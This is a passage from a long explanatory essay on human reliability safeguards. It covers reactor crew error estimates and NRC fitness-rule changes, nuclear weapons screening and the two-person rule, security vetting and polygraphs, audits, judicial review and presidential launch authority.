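action: 0.001 × 2 × 2 = 0.004

total: about 0.024, or one failure in 42.

If such a tube broke once in 300 years of a reactor's operation, and the remaining safeguards failed one time in 100 when the crew failed, this sequence would damage the core about once in 1.25 million years.

If the instruments are misleading, SPAR-H multiplies the diagnosis figure by 50, which would raise it from 0.02 to 1. A correction that keeps probabilities from exceeding 1 when several conditions are bad lowers it to about 0.5. The crew is then expected to fail about half the time, and the core damage rate rises to about one in 60,000 years. That is still below the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000 years for all causes together, but it is 20 times the first estimate, and almost all of the difference comes from a single judgement about the instruments.

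A second operator who checks the first reduces the risk, but like two tired pilots, they may fail together, because they share instruments, training and first impressions. Under the formula for highly dependent errors in Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's standard 1983 handbook, once the first person has failed, the second fails with probability (1 + *p*)/2, where *p* is the second person's usual failure rate. If *p* is 0.02 for both, that probability is 51 per cent, so both fail about one time in 100, compared with one in 2,500 if their errors were independent.

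The analysis helps find weak points. If misleading instruments raise the risk so much, the plant has a strong reason to improve them. But many of the basic figures come from expert judgement rather than large datasets, because serious accidents are rare.

### Predictions against real crews

An international study tested such predictions at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators handled simulated accidents, including broken steam generator tubes, and 13 teams of analysts who had not seen the results predicted how often the crews would fail. In the difficult version of the tube accident, a steam pipe also broke, which hid some of the usual symptoms.

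| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Isolate the damaged steam generator, simple version | 1 of 14 |
| Isolate the damaged steam generator, difficult version | 7 of 14 |
| Respond to a leaking relief valve when the indicator showed it open | 0 of 7 |
| Respond to a leaking relief valve when the indicator wrongly showed it closed | 7 of 7 |

Crews failed if they missed a time limit, which was 20 to 25 minutes for isolating the steam generator and five minutes for the valve. The valve result closely resembles Three Mile Island. Despite decades of better training, crews could not recognise a false indicator within five minutes.

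The analysts were better at ranking the tasks by difficulty than at predicting failure rates. Their estimates for a single task often differed by a factor of ten or more and tended to be too optimistic for the hardest tasks. Many of the methods did not account well for how crews work out what is happening. A later study at an American plant found that teams using the same method could also reach quite different answers.

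Fourteen crews are too few to check small probabilities. Even if none of them fails at a task, the true failure rate could be as high as 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The study could therefore expose serious overconfidence, but it could not confirm an estimate such as one in 42. The crews also knew that something would go wrong, and the simulator was not an exact copy of their own control room.

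### The first minutes of an accident

Because people are least reliable when they are surprised and short of time, designers try not to depend on them at the start of an accident. Sensors trigger a reactor shutdown within seconds and start the emergency pumps. Safety analyses for many plants assume that operators do nothing useful for the first 10 to 30 minutes, and Britain's Sizewell B uses the 30-minute figure. The AP1000, a newer American design used at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, relies on gravity and natural circulation and should keep its core cool for 72 hours without operators or outside power.

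This gives a crew time to work through its procedures and call for help. But it protects more against operators who fail to act than against those who do the wrong thing. At Three Mile Island the emergency pumps started without human help, and the accident became severe because the operators reduced the flow. Modern procedures therefore specify when operators may stop emergency cooling.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

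On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and remove unnecessary burdens. In June 2026 the agency proposed changes to its security and fitness rules. Plants would randomly drug-test most of their own employees at a rate of 25 per cent a year, down from 50. The 50 per cent rate would remain for licensed operators, guards, contractors and supervisors of safety-related work.

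Plants could also test saliva instead of urine in every situation. Refresher training on fitness for duty would be every two years instead of every year. Plants would no longer have to audit the drug-testing laboratories or send the NRC annual reports on fatigue.

The NRC bases the lower testing rate on about 35 years of results, in which plant employees consistently tested positive less often than contractors. Saliva tests should make cheating harder, because a collector can watch the worker provide the sample. Government inspectors already visit each laboratory twice a year, and plants would still have to send disguised samples. The NRC estimates that the whole package, most of which concerns security, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes would remove unnecessary burden "without compromising security" (NRC, 2026). The law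 firm Pillsbury, which advises nuclear companies, called the reforms a potential "win-win".

One argument against the proposal is that those test results come from employees who faced the higher testing rate, so they do not show how many would take drugs if tests were half as frequent. The change would also affect people whose mistakes can matter in an accident. At Three Mile Island, emergency water did not reach the steam generators for the first eight minutes because someone had left valves closed that should have been open. Many of the maintenance workers who handle such equipment could face the lower rate under the proposal, although their supervisors would not. Without the annual fatigue reports, the NRC would also find it harder to notice if exhaustion became more common across the industry.

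The proposed changes go further for new kinds of reactors. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published in May, would let some plants design their own fitness programmes, with the agency's approval. According to Pillsbury, a company would have to show either that the radiation dose from an accident would stay within 10 millisieverts even if operators did nothing, or that no credible human error could cause a higher dose. Ten millisieverts is about three years of natural background radiation in the United States.

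Changes to the rules for operators' licences are less advanced. In *The Future of Operator Licensing*, a presentation from February 2026, the NRC said it expected to propose revisions that April. A large package of licensing reforms followed on 1 July, but Power Magazine's list of the eight affected parts of the regulations did not include the rules on operators' licences.

Human controls could reasonably be relaxed at a reactor where no operator could cause a serious release of radiation, because strict drug tests and limits on working hours would add little to public safety there. But somebody has to decide which human errors are credible, and the analysts at Halden underestimated how often trained crews would fail at the hardest tasks.

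## Nuclear weapons personnel: reliability screening and the two-person rule

The rules for reactor operators mainly address mistakes, exhaustion and drugs. People who work with nuclear weapons could also damage, steal or fire one on purpose. The United States therefore screens them before they start and monitors them while they do the job. It also forbids any of them to be alone with a weapon. Neither rule applies to the president, who can order a nuclear attack on his own authority.

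### The sergeant at Sculthorpe

In 1958 an American sergeant at RAF Sculthorpe, a bomber base in the east of England, shut himself in a building with a pistol and threatened to kill himself. According to some accounts, the building contained nuclear weapons and he threatened to fire at one. Colleagues eventually persuaded him to come out. A bullet would have been very unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion, but it might have set off a bomb's conventional explosives and scattered radioactive material.

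The incident strengthened the case for psychological screening. A security clearance is meant to establish that someone is loyal and discreet, but such people can still have breakdowns. In October 1958 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, finished a study led by Fred Iklé on unauthorised detonations. The study recommended closer screening, coded locks on weapons and procedures that no one could carry out alone. By the early 1960s the Department of Defense had introduced the screening scheme that became the personnel reliability program (PRP).

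### Choosing people

The Department of Defense's current rules, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022), divide the jobs that require certification into two classes. People in "critical" positions can help to launch a weapon, control the codes, or have both access to a weapon and enough technical knowledge to tamper with it unnoticed. People in "controlled" positions, such as crane operators and many guards, either have access without that knowledge or protect the weapons. Cooks and clerks on the same base need no certification. The armed services must keep the number of certified positions to the minimum the mission requires.

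A certifying official, who must know the staff well enough to judge them continually, decides whether each candidate is reliable. Candidates must be dependable, alert, emotionally stable, honest and loyal to the United States, and have a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". The official reads the candidate's personnel file and checks that a recent background investigation found nothing disqualifying. Medical staff review the health records. Finally, the official interviews the candidate in person, which must be done separately from the routine welcome for new arrivals.

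Warning signs include large debts, unexplained wealth, heavy drinking and a history of breaking rules. Most do not automatically disqualify a candidate. For example, the official may overlook debts from a divorce or a medical emergency. But candidates are disqualified if they have sold illegal drugs, if they have ever taken a drug that can cause flashbacks, or if the official has simply lost confidence in them.

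Much therefore depends on one person's common sense. Herbert Abrams, a radiologist and arms-control researcher, thought this was not enough. In *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991), he called for a doctor to examine every candidate, a standardised psychological test, and an interview to assess emotional stability. The current manual does not require any of these for every candidate. A doctor has to evaluate a candidate only if the medical records are inadequate, and consults a mental health specialist only if there seems to be a reason to.

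The Department of Energy, whose contractors build and dismantle the warheads, runs a parallel scheme called the Human Reliability Program. It is closer to what Abrams wanted. Staff have a yearly medical assessment that includes a psychological interview, and they take a written psychological test when they start and every three years after that. As with psychiatric tests for pilots, most of the people these tests flag will be harmless.

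### Monitoring and removing people

After certification, people remain under what the manual calls continuing evaluation. The certifying official must watch how they behave on and off duty, and can see their medical, police and credit records. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds a drug test every calendar year for certified military personnel. Some people who handle launch codes and orders also face random polygraph examinations.

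Everyone in the programme must report anything that might make them or a colleague unreliable, including illness, medication and stress. As with pilots, people who report their own problems may lose work they value, which can discourage reporting. To reduce this deterrent, the manual lets an official suspend someone for up to three months, and extend the suspension to a year, without starting decertification. A person who is grieving or taking a strong painkiller can step aside and come back. Any sign of suicidal behaviour leads to suspension until a specialist has assessed the person.

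Decertification is more serious. The official must give written reasons within 15 working days, a more senior official reviews the case, and the result goes on the person's permanent record. The person can be reinstated if the original reason no longer applies. For instance, someone decertified for an alcohol disorder must first complete intensive treatment and a year of aftercare, and then pass a psychological evaluation.

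### What the two-person rule requires

The Department of Energy defines its version of the two-person rule in *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* as ensuring that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) had a similar aim, to stop a lone individual from carrying out a wrong or unauthorised act on a weapon. The U.S. Air Force specified what each member of the team needed:

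- certification under the PRP
- training in nuclear safety and security, and knowledge of the requirements for the task
- the ability to detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure promptly
- official assignment to the task.

When a technician replaces a part inside a warhead, a certified guard who does not know the procedure cannot serve as the second person, because the guard could not tell a correct step from sabotage. The Department of Defense also forbids pairing two people who have only interim certification, which officials may grant before a background investigation is complete.

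The 2013 instruction allowed people to break the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatened lives or a weapon's security, but it did not count war exercises as emergencies. The U.S. Air Force (2020) later moved the rule into a broader instruction, which also requires people to report unreliable colleagues at once.

Equipment enforces the rule in some places. In the control centres for missile silos, two officers have to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains. In the system Abrams described, four officers in two separate centres had to agree to a launch, and any other centre in the squadron could send a command to block it. When he wrote, submarine missiles had no coded locks, so a captain and several officers acting together could have launched them without an order. In the late 1990s the Navy added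 a device that requires a code from outside the submarine.

### How much a second person helps

Suppose each of two technicians fails to notice a dangerous mistake one time in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss it

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one time in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each technician's failures have a cause that affects them both, such as an error in the instructions they are following. These shared failures happen

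0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or one time in 10,000.

The remaining failures are independent and coincide less than once in a million times. The team therefore fails about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times the rate from simple multiplication. The one-tenth share is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for weapons crews.

A third technician who relied on the same instructions would make almost no difference, because the shared failures would still happen once in 10,000 times. Training that halved everyone's failure rate would lower the combined failure rate to one in 20,000. Reducing the shared portion of failures from a tenth to a hundredth would lower it to about one in 91,000. Making the two people's errors independent is therefore more useful than adding a third person or making each of them somewhat better, and the same is true of two AI models that tend to make the same mistakes.

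Splitting a secret between two people also gives little protection against someone who can threaten them both, although it does protect the secret from a dishonest employee. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, begins with two robberies. In 1983 robbers entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards held the keys and each knew part of the vault's combination. An employee had told the gang which guards these were. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both of them and left with about three tons of gold. In 2004 a gang threatened the families of two officials at the Northern Bank in Belfast, who then let the robbers take £26.5 million.

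### Decertifications

Abrams obtained the Pentagon's annual figures for people who lost their certification.

| Year | People in the PRP | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

About 66,000 decertifications took place from 1975 to 1990. Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of them and alcohol for about 11 per cent. Most of the others were for convictions, poor attitude, negligence or abnormal behaviour. Abrams attributed the fall in the 1980s mainly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981.

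These numbers can support opposite conclusions. Officials did remove thousands of people every year, but those people had all passed the screening first. A low removal rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean better recruits or less vigilant supervisors.

The 1990 figure counts everyone who lost certification during the year, so it does not support Abrams's inference that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. If each person had been unfit for six months before losing certification, the average number at any moment would have been about 950. Many had a poor attitude or had smoked marijuana, which does not make someone likely to misuse a weapon. But the figure also omits everyone whom officials never caught.

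The same numbers show how much the two-person rule can add to screening. If everyone certified in 1990 had worked in random pairs, about one pair in 1,200 would have consisted of two people who lost their certification that year. That is far lower than the rate of one in 35 for individuals, but it still comes to about 27 pairs. The real number could have been higher, because people who take drugs often take them with colleagues.

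### Four men at Bangor

The submarine base at Bangor in Washington State had 1,024 certified people. Between January 1989 and January 1990, four men connected with the base, all of whom had been certified, were involved in killings or suicide.

The first was an 18-year-old marine who shot himself while on duty in a guard tower. For weeks, according to Abrams, he had talked about suicide and stuck a needle and thread into his arms. He also told people he had died in Vietnam as a soldier in an earlier life. In July a technician on a missile submarine murdered an elderly couple after answering their advertisement. In August police arrested a reserve commander for stabbing two people to death. In January 1990 another submarine technician shot two crewmates, then a pawnshop clerk, and finally himself, according to the official account, which a lawyer for his family disputed. Both technicians were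 in critical positions, on the crews that would carry out an order to fire.

Colleagues knew about some of the warning signs. The marine would have lost his certification if anyone had reported his behaviour. The Navy found that the second technician was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered gun and claim to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. When the Navy reviewed the first technician's records, however, it reportedly found no problem with the screening.

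None of the four men misused a nuclear weapon. Abrams thought a lone serviceman running amok at the controls was a much smaller danger than psychological problems that made people less efficient and reliable. The Bangor cases are better evidence about screening than about the risk of an unauthorised launch. They show that a person can pass every stage of screening and still be violent, and that colleagues may not report even alarming behaviour.

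### Six missing warheads

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 bomber with cruise missiles that the Air Force was retiring. The missiles were supposed to carry dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The airmen who collected the missiles from storage did not check them properly, and neither did those who moved and loaded them. A member of the flight crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which all had dummy warheads.

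The bomber sat overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. It then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where it sat for hours before someone noticed the warheads. Nobody knew they were missing for about 36 hours. The Air Force dismissed several commanders and withdrew the certification of about 65 people.

Several people at Minot had a chance to catch the mistake, but their checks were not independent. Everyone expected dummy warheads and seems to have assumed that somebody else had looked. Investigators found that discipline around nuclear weapons had been declining for years, so the same neglect affected one team after another. Screening for alcohol abuse, debt and mental illness would not have caught this neglect, because the people involved had none of these problems.

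### Cheating by missile officers

Missile launch officers took monthly tests of their knowledge of procedures and codes. In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers in messages, which agents had discovered while investigating drug use. By the end of the month the Air Force had implicated 92 officers, about half of the launch officers at the base. Some had cheated, and others had known about it and said nothing.

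The pass mark was 90 per cent, and the Air Force said most of the officers could probably have passed honestly. But commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100 per cent. The Air Force later replaced the scores with pass or fail grades.

Each of these officers held a certification that requires honesty, among other qualities, and each had to report unreliable colleagues. These safeguards failed together because the officers shared the same incentive and regarded cheating as normal. The cheating also made the test results useless as evidence, since a perfect score might reflect either knowledge or answers received by text message.

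Drug tests have gaps too. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen over a drug ring at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, and that some of the airmen guarding its nuclear missiles had taken LSD. The military had dropped LSD from its routine tests in 2006 because so few people tested positive.

### No known unauthorised detonation

No nuclear weapon is known to have exploded by accident or without authority. This is the most important fact in favour of the system, but the record is short. The United States has had nuclear weapons for 81 years, so by the 3/*n* rule we can be 95 per cent confident only that such explosions happen less than once every 27 years on average.

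Counting weapons gives a stronger result. Adding up the size of the American stockpile in each year since 1945 gives roughly 1.1 million weapon-years, which puts the upper bound at about one explosion per 370,000 weapon-years. For today's stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, that is a rate of at most about one explosion per century. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone cannot establish this. The calculation also treats 1950s bombs as equivalent to modern ones, which have much better locks and safety devices.

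Even if the risk is tiny, it is hard to say how much screening reduces it, because a disturbed person who reached a modern weapon would still need codes and specialist knowledge to set it off. According to Abrams, in 1991 Britain did not screen its nuclear personnel beyond the normal checks for the armed forces and had no coded locks on its weapons, yet it had no unauthorised explosion either. This shows that a country can avoid such an explosion without extra screening, but Britain had far fewer weapons, so it does not show that screening is useless.

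Theft, by contrast, has happened, though the known thefts were of nuclear material, not complete weapons. Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. That is a good reason to use controls on employees in addition to fences, though it does not show which of those controls work.

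### When more people make things less safe

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire and gave three reasons in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004).

First, an extra guard may help the attackers. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, the chance of employing at least one such guard is 0.5 per cent at a site with five guards and nearly 5 per cent at a site with 50. Sagan called this a common-mode error, because one traitor can disable the defences that the other guards depend on. Second, people may shirk when they think somebody else will do the work, as the teams at Minot seem to have done. Third, managers who feel protected by extra safeguards may take more risks.

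Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that Sagan's illustration of shirking depended heavily on its assumptions. In Sagan's version, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each extra guard. If *e* is the effectiveness of each of *n* guards, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Bunn still accepted that guards affect one another and so cannot be treated like spare parts, and he added that hurried recruitment could mean tired guards and weaker background checks.

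| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption about shirking, two guards are ideal and six are useless. Bunn found this implausible because many sites have large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently think they are useful. If guards shirk less than Sagan assumed, adding more keeps helping up to a much larger number. But nobody had data to show which assumption was closest to reality.

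Bunn also argued that larger guard forces can have benefits. One traitor could be disastrous among five guards facing three attackers, but should make little difference among 20. Guards who expect to lose may run away, while a larger force may stand and fight. A very small force may not have enough people to apply a two-person rule. Bunn noted that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

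In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made the problem worse, but overconfidence did not make the system backfire. A simulation can show that Sagan's argument is consistent, but it can't measure how much real guards shirk.

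The disagreement is smaller for the two-person rule than for guard forces. Hiring another guard may give one more person the chance to let attackers in, but requiring a second person for a task forces a traitor to find an accomplice or deceive a trained colleague. The American rules both keep the number of people with access low and forbid any of them to work on a weapon alone. Sagan's point about shirking still applies, because the second person may stop paying attention.

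Bunn proposed using mock attacks, in which guards and attackers fight with harmless laser weapons, to settle the question of guard numbers. American nuclear sites already hold such exercises, which have exposed weaknesses. But the guards know when an exercise is under way, and people are least likely to shirk when they know someone is testing them.

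## Officials: vetting, divided powers and review of decisions

Governments investigate the character of some officials, limit what any one of them can do alone, and let other people correct their decisions afterwards. They do little to test officials' competence. A finance minister is not tested in a simulator every six months, as a pilot is, because there is no agreed list of tasks for her to perform and people may argue for decades about whether her decisions were good.

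### People who keep secrets

An American who needs access to classified information fills in a long questionnaire about her past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare her answers with police, court and credit records. For the highest clearances, they also interview her and people who know her. An adjudicator then weighs the results against 13 published guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, money and alcohol. A debt she is paying off may not matter, but lying about it could count against her. If the adjudicator denies her clearance, she can appeal.

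The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles 85 per cent of the federal government's clearance decisions (DCSA, *Personnel Vetting*, 2025). Investigators used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances every five years and those with secret clearances every ten (Vergun, *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*). Someone who ran into trouble soon after an investigation could go unnoticed for years. Under the newer system of continuous vetting, computers search criminal, financial and other records all the time and send an alert when something turns up. The Defense Department has enrolled all its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions (*Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)*, 2026).

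*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job site for people with clearances, reports about 1.13 new alerts that need action per 100 people each quarter. At that rate, 3.6 million people would generate about 160,000 alerts a year. Few of them can involve spies, so somebody still has to judge what each one means. The databases contain only what someone has recorded, such as an arrest or an unpaid loan, so they miss anything a colleague noticed but nobody recorded.

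Some agencies add a polygraph test. The machine records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions such as whether the employee has ever given secrets to an unauthorised person. But an honest employee who is afraid of not being believed may react just as a liar would.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people that includes ten spies. An agency can set a polygraph test to catch most of the spies or to clear most of the loyal staff.

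| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | about 1 in 4,200 | about 1 in 1,200 |

Before the test, each employee had a one in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Passing on the strict setting lowers that only to about one in 1,200, so a pass gives almost no reassurance. The sensitive setting is more informative, but the agency must then investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies.

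The example also assumes a more accurate polygraph than the research supports. All 57 studies that the Council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where it is clear what would count as a lie. Screening questions are much vaguer. The Council concluded that federal agencies should not rely on the test to screen employees, though it accepted that the test might deter some spies and draw confessions from others. The Department of Energy stopped using the polygraph for screening without a specific cause in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The CIA still uses the polygraph.

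### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for 23 years when he offered his services to the Soviet Embassy in Washington in April 1985. That June he handed over documents identifying more than ten people who were secretly helping the CIA and the FBI. The Soviet authorities executed several of them.

On 2 May 1986 Ames took a routine polygraph test. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. Ames explained that he worked on Soviet operations and worried that someone might approach him in Rome, his next posting. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. In 1993, when the FBI already suspected Ames, it found signs of deception in the same charts. According to a draft CIA report described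 in Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says*, he passed again in 1991 despite indications that he had lied about money.

Better evidence existed outside the test. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year but paid cash for a $540,000 house. He told colleagues that his wife came from a rich Colombian family, and the CIA did not check her finances in Colombia. In Rome he was often too drunk to work after lunch. A subordinate there searched the office records and concluded that he was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official, but she told no senior manager.

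Still, signs like these can mislead investigators. In 1988 the CIA looked into another employee who was spending far more than his salary. The money came from a spouse's inheritance, and for a year the inquiry had diverted the only investigator assigned to the betrayed sources.

The CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph test. But he already knew the details of operations in Moscow, and he sold them to the KGB out of bitterness. Ames said he might not have started spying in 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. A convicted spy's account of his motives is weak evidence, but it fits the Council's view that the test may deter spying even if it often fails to catch spies.

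### People who spend public money

Governments give the people who spend their money less chance to act alone than the people who keep their secrets. Under separation of duties, one official orders the goods, another confirms their arrival, a third approves the payment, and a fourth compares the payments with the bank statements. A clerk who invents a supplier therefore needs accomplices to get it paid. Separation of duties has a similar aim to the military two-person rule, but each person does a different part of the job and nobody has to watch a colleague work.

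Small offices often don't have enough staff to divide the work among four people. Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, a town of about 16,000, controlled almost every step herself. Over two decades she stole about $53 million through a bank account that appeared to belong to the town, and the outside auditors approved the books each year. In 2011, while she was on holiday, a colleague asked the bank for all the town's statements and found the account. Many banks make staff take two weeks off in a row because a fraud is hard to maintain while away from work.

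An audit checks spending after the event, and its effect is unusually well measured. From 2003, Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors, who published their findings on how each had used federal money. The lottery could draw the same municipality more than once, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare municipalities already audited with those facing their first audit. Because the lottery determined which municipalities were in each group, other differences between the groups should roughly cancel out. The data covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (2020).

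A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent, for example from 50 corrupt acts found to about 46, and made subsequent legal action 20 per cent more likely. The reduction is modest, but every mayor knew that the lottery might pick his town next, so even those in the comparison group had a reason to avoid corruption. The study therefore measures what an actual audit adds to the threat of one, and the whole programme may have had a larger effect. On the other hand, some officials may have learned from their first audit how to hide corruption better.

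Even so, this evidence is stronger than any for pilots' simulator checks, because Brazil could safely choose at random which towns to audit.

### Judges

Judges have great power over individuals, and in many countries they are hard to dismiss. US federal judges can serve for life and never have to retake an examination. Other people can still review their decisions, which is easier when judges must write down their reasons. A higher court can then see which facts the judge relied on, which rule she applied and whether her conclusion follows. It does not need to know whether these were her real motives. Berjon expected a similar kind of explanation from doctors. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure uses such institutions to answer the claim that human minds are as opaque as AI.

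Judges must also withdraw from a case if they have a personal interest in it. In the United States they usually decide for themselves whether to withdraw. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal found that 131 federal judges had broken the law by hearing 685 cases since 2010 that involved companies in which they or their families held shares. Congress responded by requiring judges to publish their financial disclosures online, which lets the parties to a case check for conflicts of interest.

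The losing side can usually appeal. US federal appeals courts reverse fewer than one in ten of the decisions they review, while the Supreme Court reverses about seven in ten. Neither figure measures how often lower courts are wrong. Appeals courts have to consider many hopeless cases, while the Supreme Court picks a few dozen a year from thousands and has little reason to pick those it thinks the lower court got right.

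Researchers can estimate how often appeals catch mistakes only when they have another way to learn the truth. In 2008 the law professor Brandon Garrett studied the first 200 Americans whom DNA tests had cleared after conviction. Courts had issued written decisions on appeals or later challenges in 133 of the cases, and had reversed only 14 per cent of those convictions before the DNA results. These were mostly rape and murder cases, so the figure may not hold for other crimes, but it is low for a safeguard against convicting the innocent. One reason it is low is that appeal courts mainly ask whether the trial followed the law and seldom reconsider the evidence.

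### Heads of government

A US president needs no security clearance, medical certificate or professional qualification. The Constitution requires only that he be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old, and resident in the country for 14 years. Voters choose him, courts can block his orders, and Congress can refuse him money or remove him. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can also suspend him by declaring him unable to do the job, but never have.

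A good reason not to vet candidates for character or judgement is that an agency with the power to disqualify them could also keep out the government's opponents. Democracies therefore accept some unfit leaders and rely on correcting their decisions, with mixed success. *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) gives two recent examples. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump send National Guard troops into Chicago over the objections of Illinois. In June 2026 both houses of Congress voted to withdraw American troops from the war with Iran, but the resolution did not have the force of law and the war continued.

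A court or a later government can correct a decision about a budget or a troop deployment by reversing it, but neither can correct a decision to launch a nuclear strike, because nobody can recall a missile after launch.

### Major Hering's question

The president can order a nuclear attack at any time. He identifies himself to the Pentagon with a code from a card he carries, and the military passes the order to the crews. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing, he does not need the agreement of any general or of Congress, and neither can overrule him. The code confirms his identity, but not that he is sober, well informed or sane.

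Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued shot-down pilots in Vietnam, noticed this in 1973 while training to be a missile launch officer. He told Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) that he was satisfied with the controls on crews, who work in pairs and confirm each order with each other. But nobody had described any controls on the president. After class he asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president", in the words reported by Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*

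The instructor told Hering to put the question in writing. He did so, adding that he would turn his key if ordered but would have a conflict of conscience. The Air Force removed him from the course about six days before graduation and told him he did not need to know the answer. He replied that he did, "because I am a human being" (Slate, *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age*, 2011). After two years of appeals he had to leave the Air Force, and he became a long-distance lorry driver.

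Under the military's reliability programme, an officer who drinks heavily or takes strong painkillers may lose access to nuclear weapons, at least temporarily, but nobody has the job of assessing a president's mind before he receives the launch codes. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that President Kennedy took strong pain medication and that President Nixon drank heavily before he resigned. Both kept their authority to launch. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argued that Trump showed many psychological traits that could lead to an unwise nuclear attack.

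### Why one person decides

The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a restriction on the generals. After the bombing of Nagasaki in 1945, President Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission.

During the Cold War, deterrence became another argument for letting the president decide alone. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. By some estimates, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. If he needed a second person's consent, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing that person or cutting off communications. The enemy is less likely to attack if it expects one person to decide quickly and crews to carry out the decision.

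This is also the best reply to Hering. If every crew judged the president's sanity for itself, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would be launched. Officers in an underground bunker also would not know why he had given the order. But senior commanders would know more, so the argument does not rule out a check at their level.

At present that check is mostly informal. Officers must refuse illegal orders, and Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would ask questions if a president demanded a strike for no apparent reason. The Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts are more likely to lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal. Greg Weaver, another nuclear expert Knight-Boyle interviewed, was more worried about a president who behaved erratically during a war, when a strike is easier to justify, than about one who went mad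 in peacetime.

Officials have sometimes improvised checks on the president's power to order a nuclear strike. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Nixon's behaviour, told commanders to check any nuclear order with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers to involve him if Trump gave such an order. Neither man had the legal power to stop a launch, and a safeguard that depends on officers disobeying the president could weaken civilian control of the military.

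### Proposals for a second decision-maker

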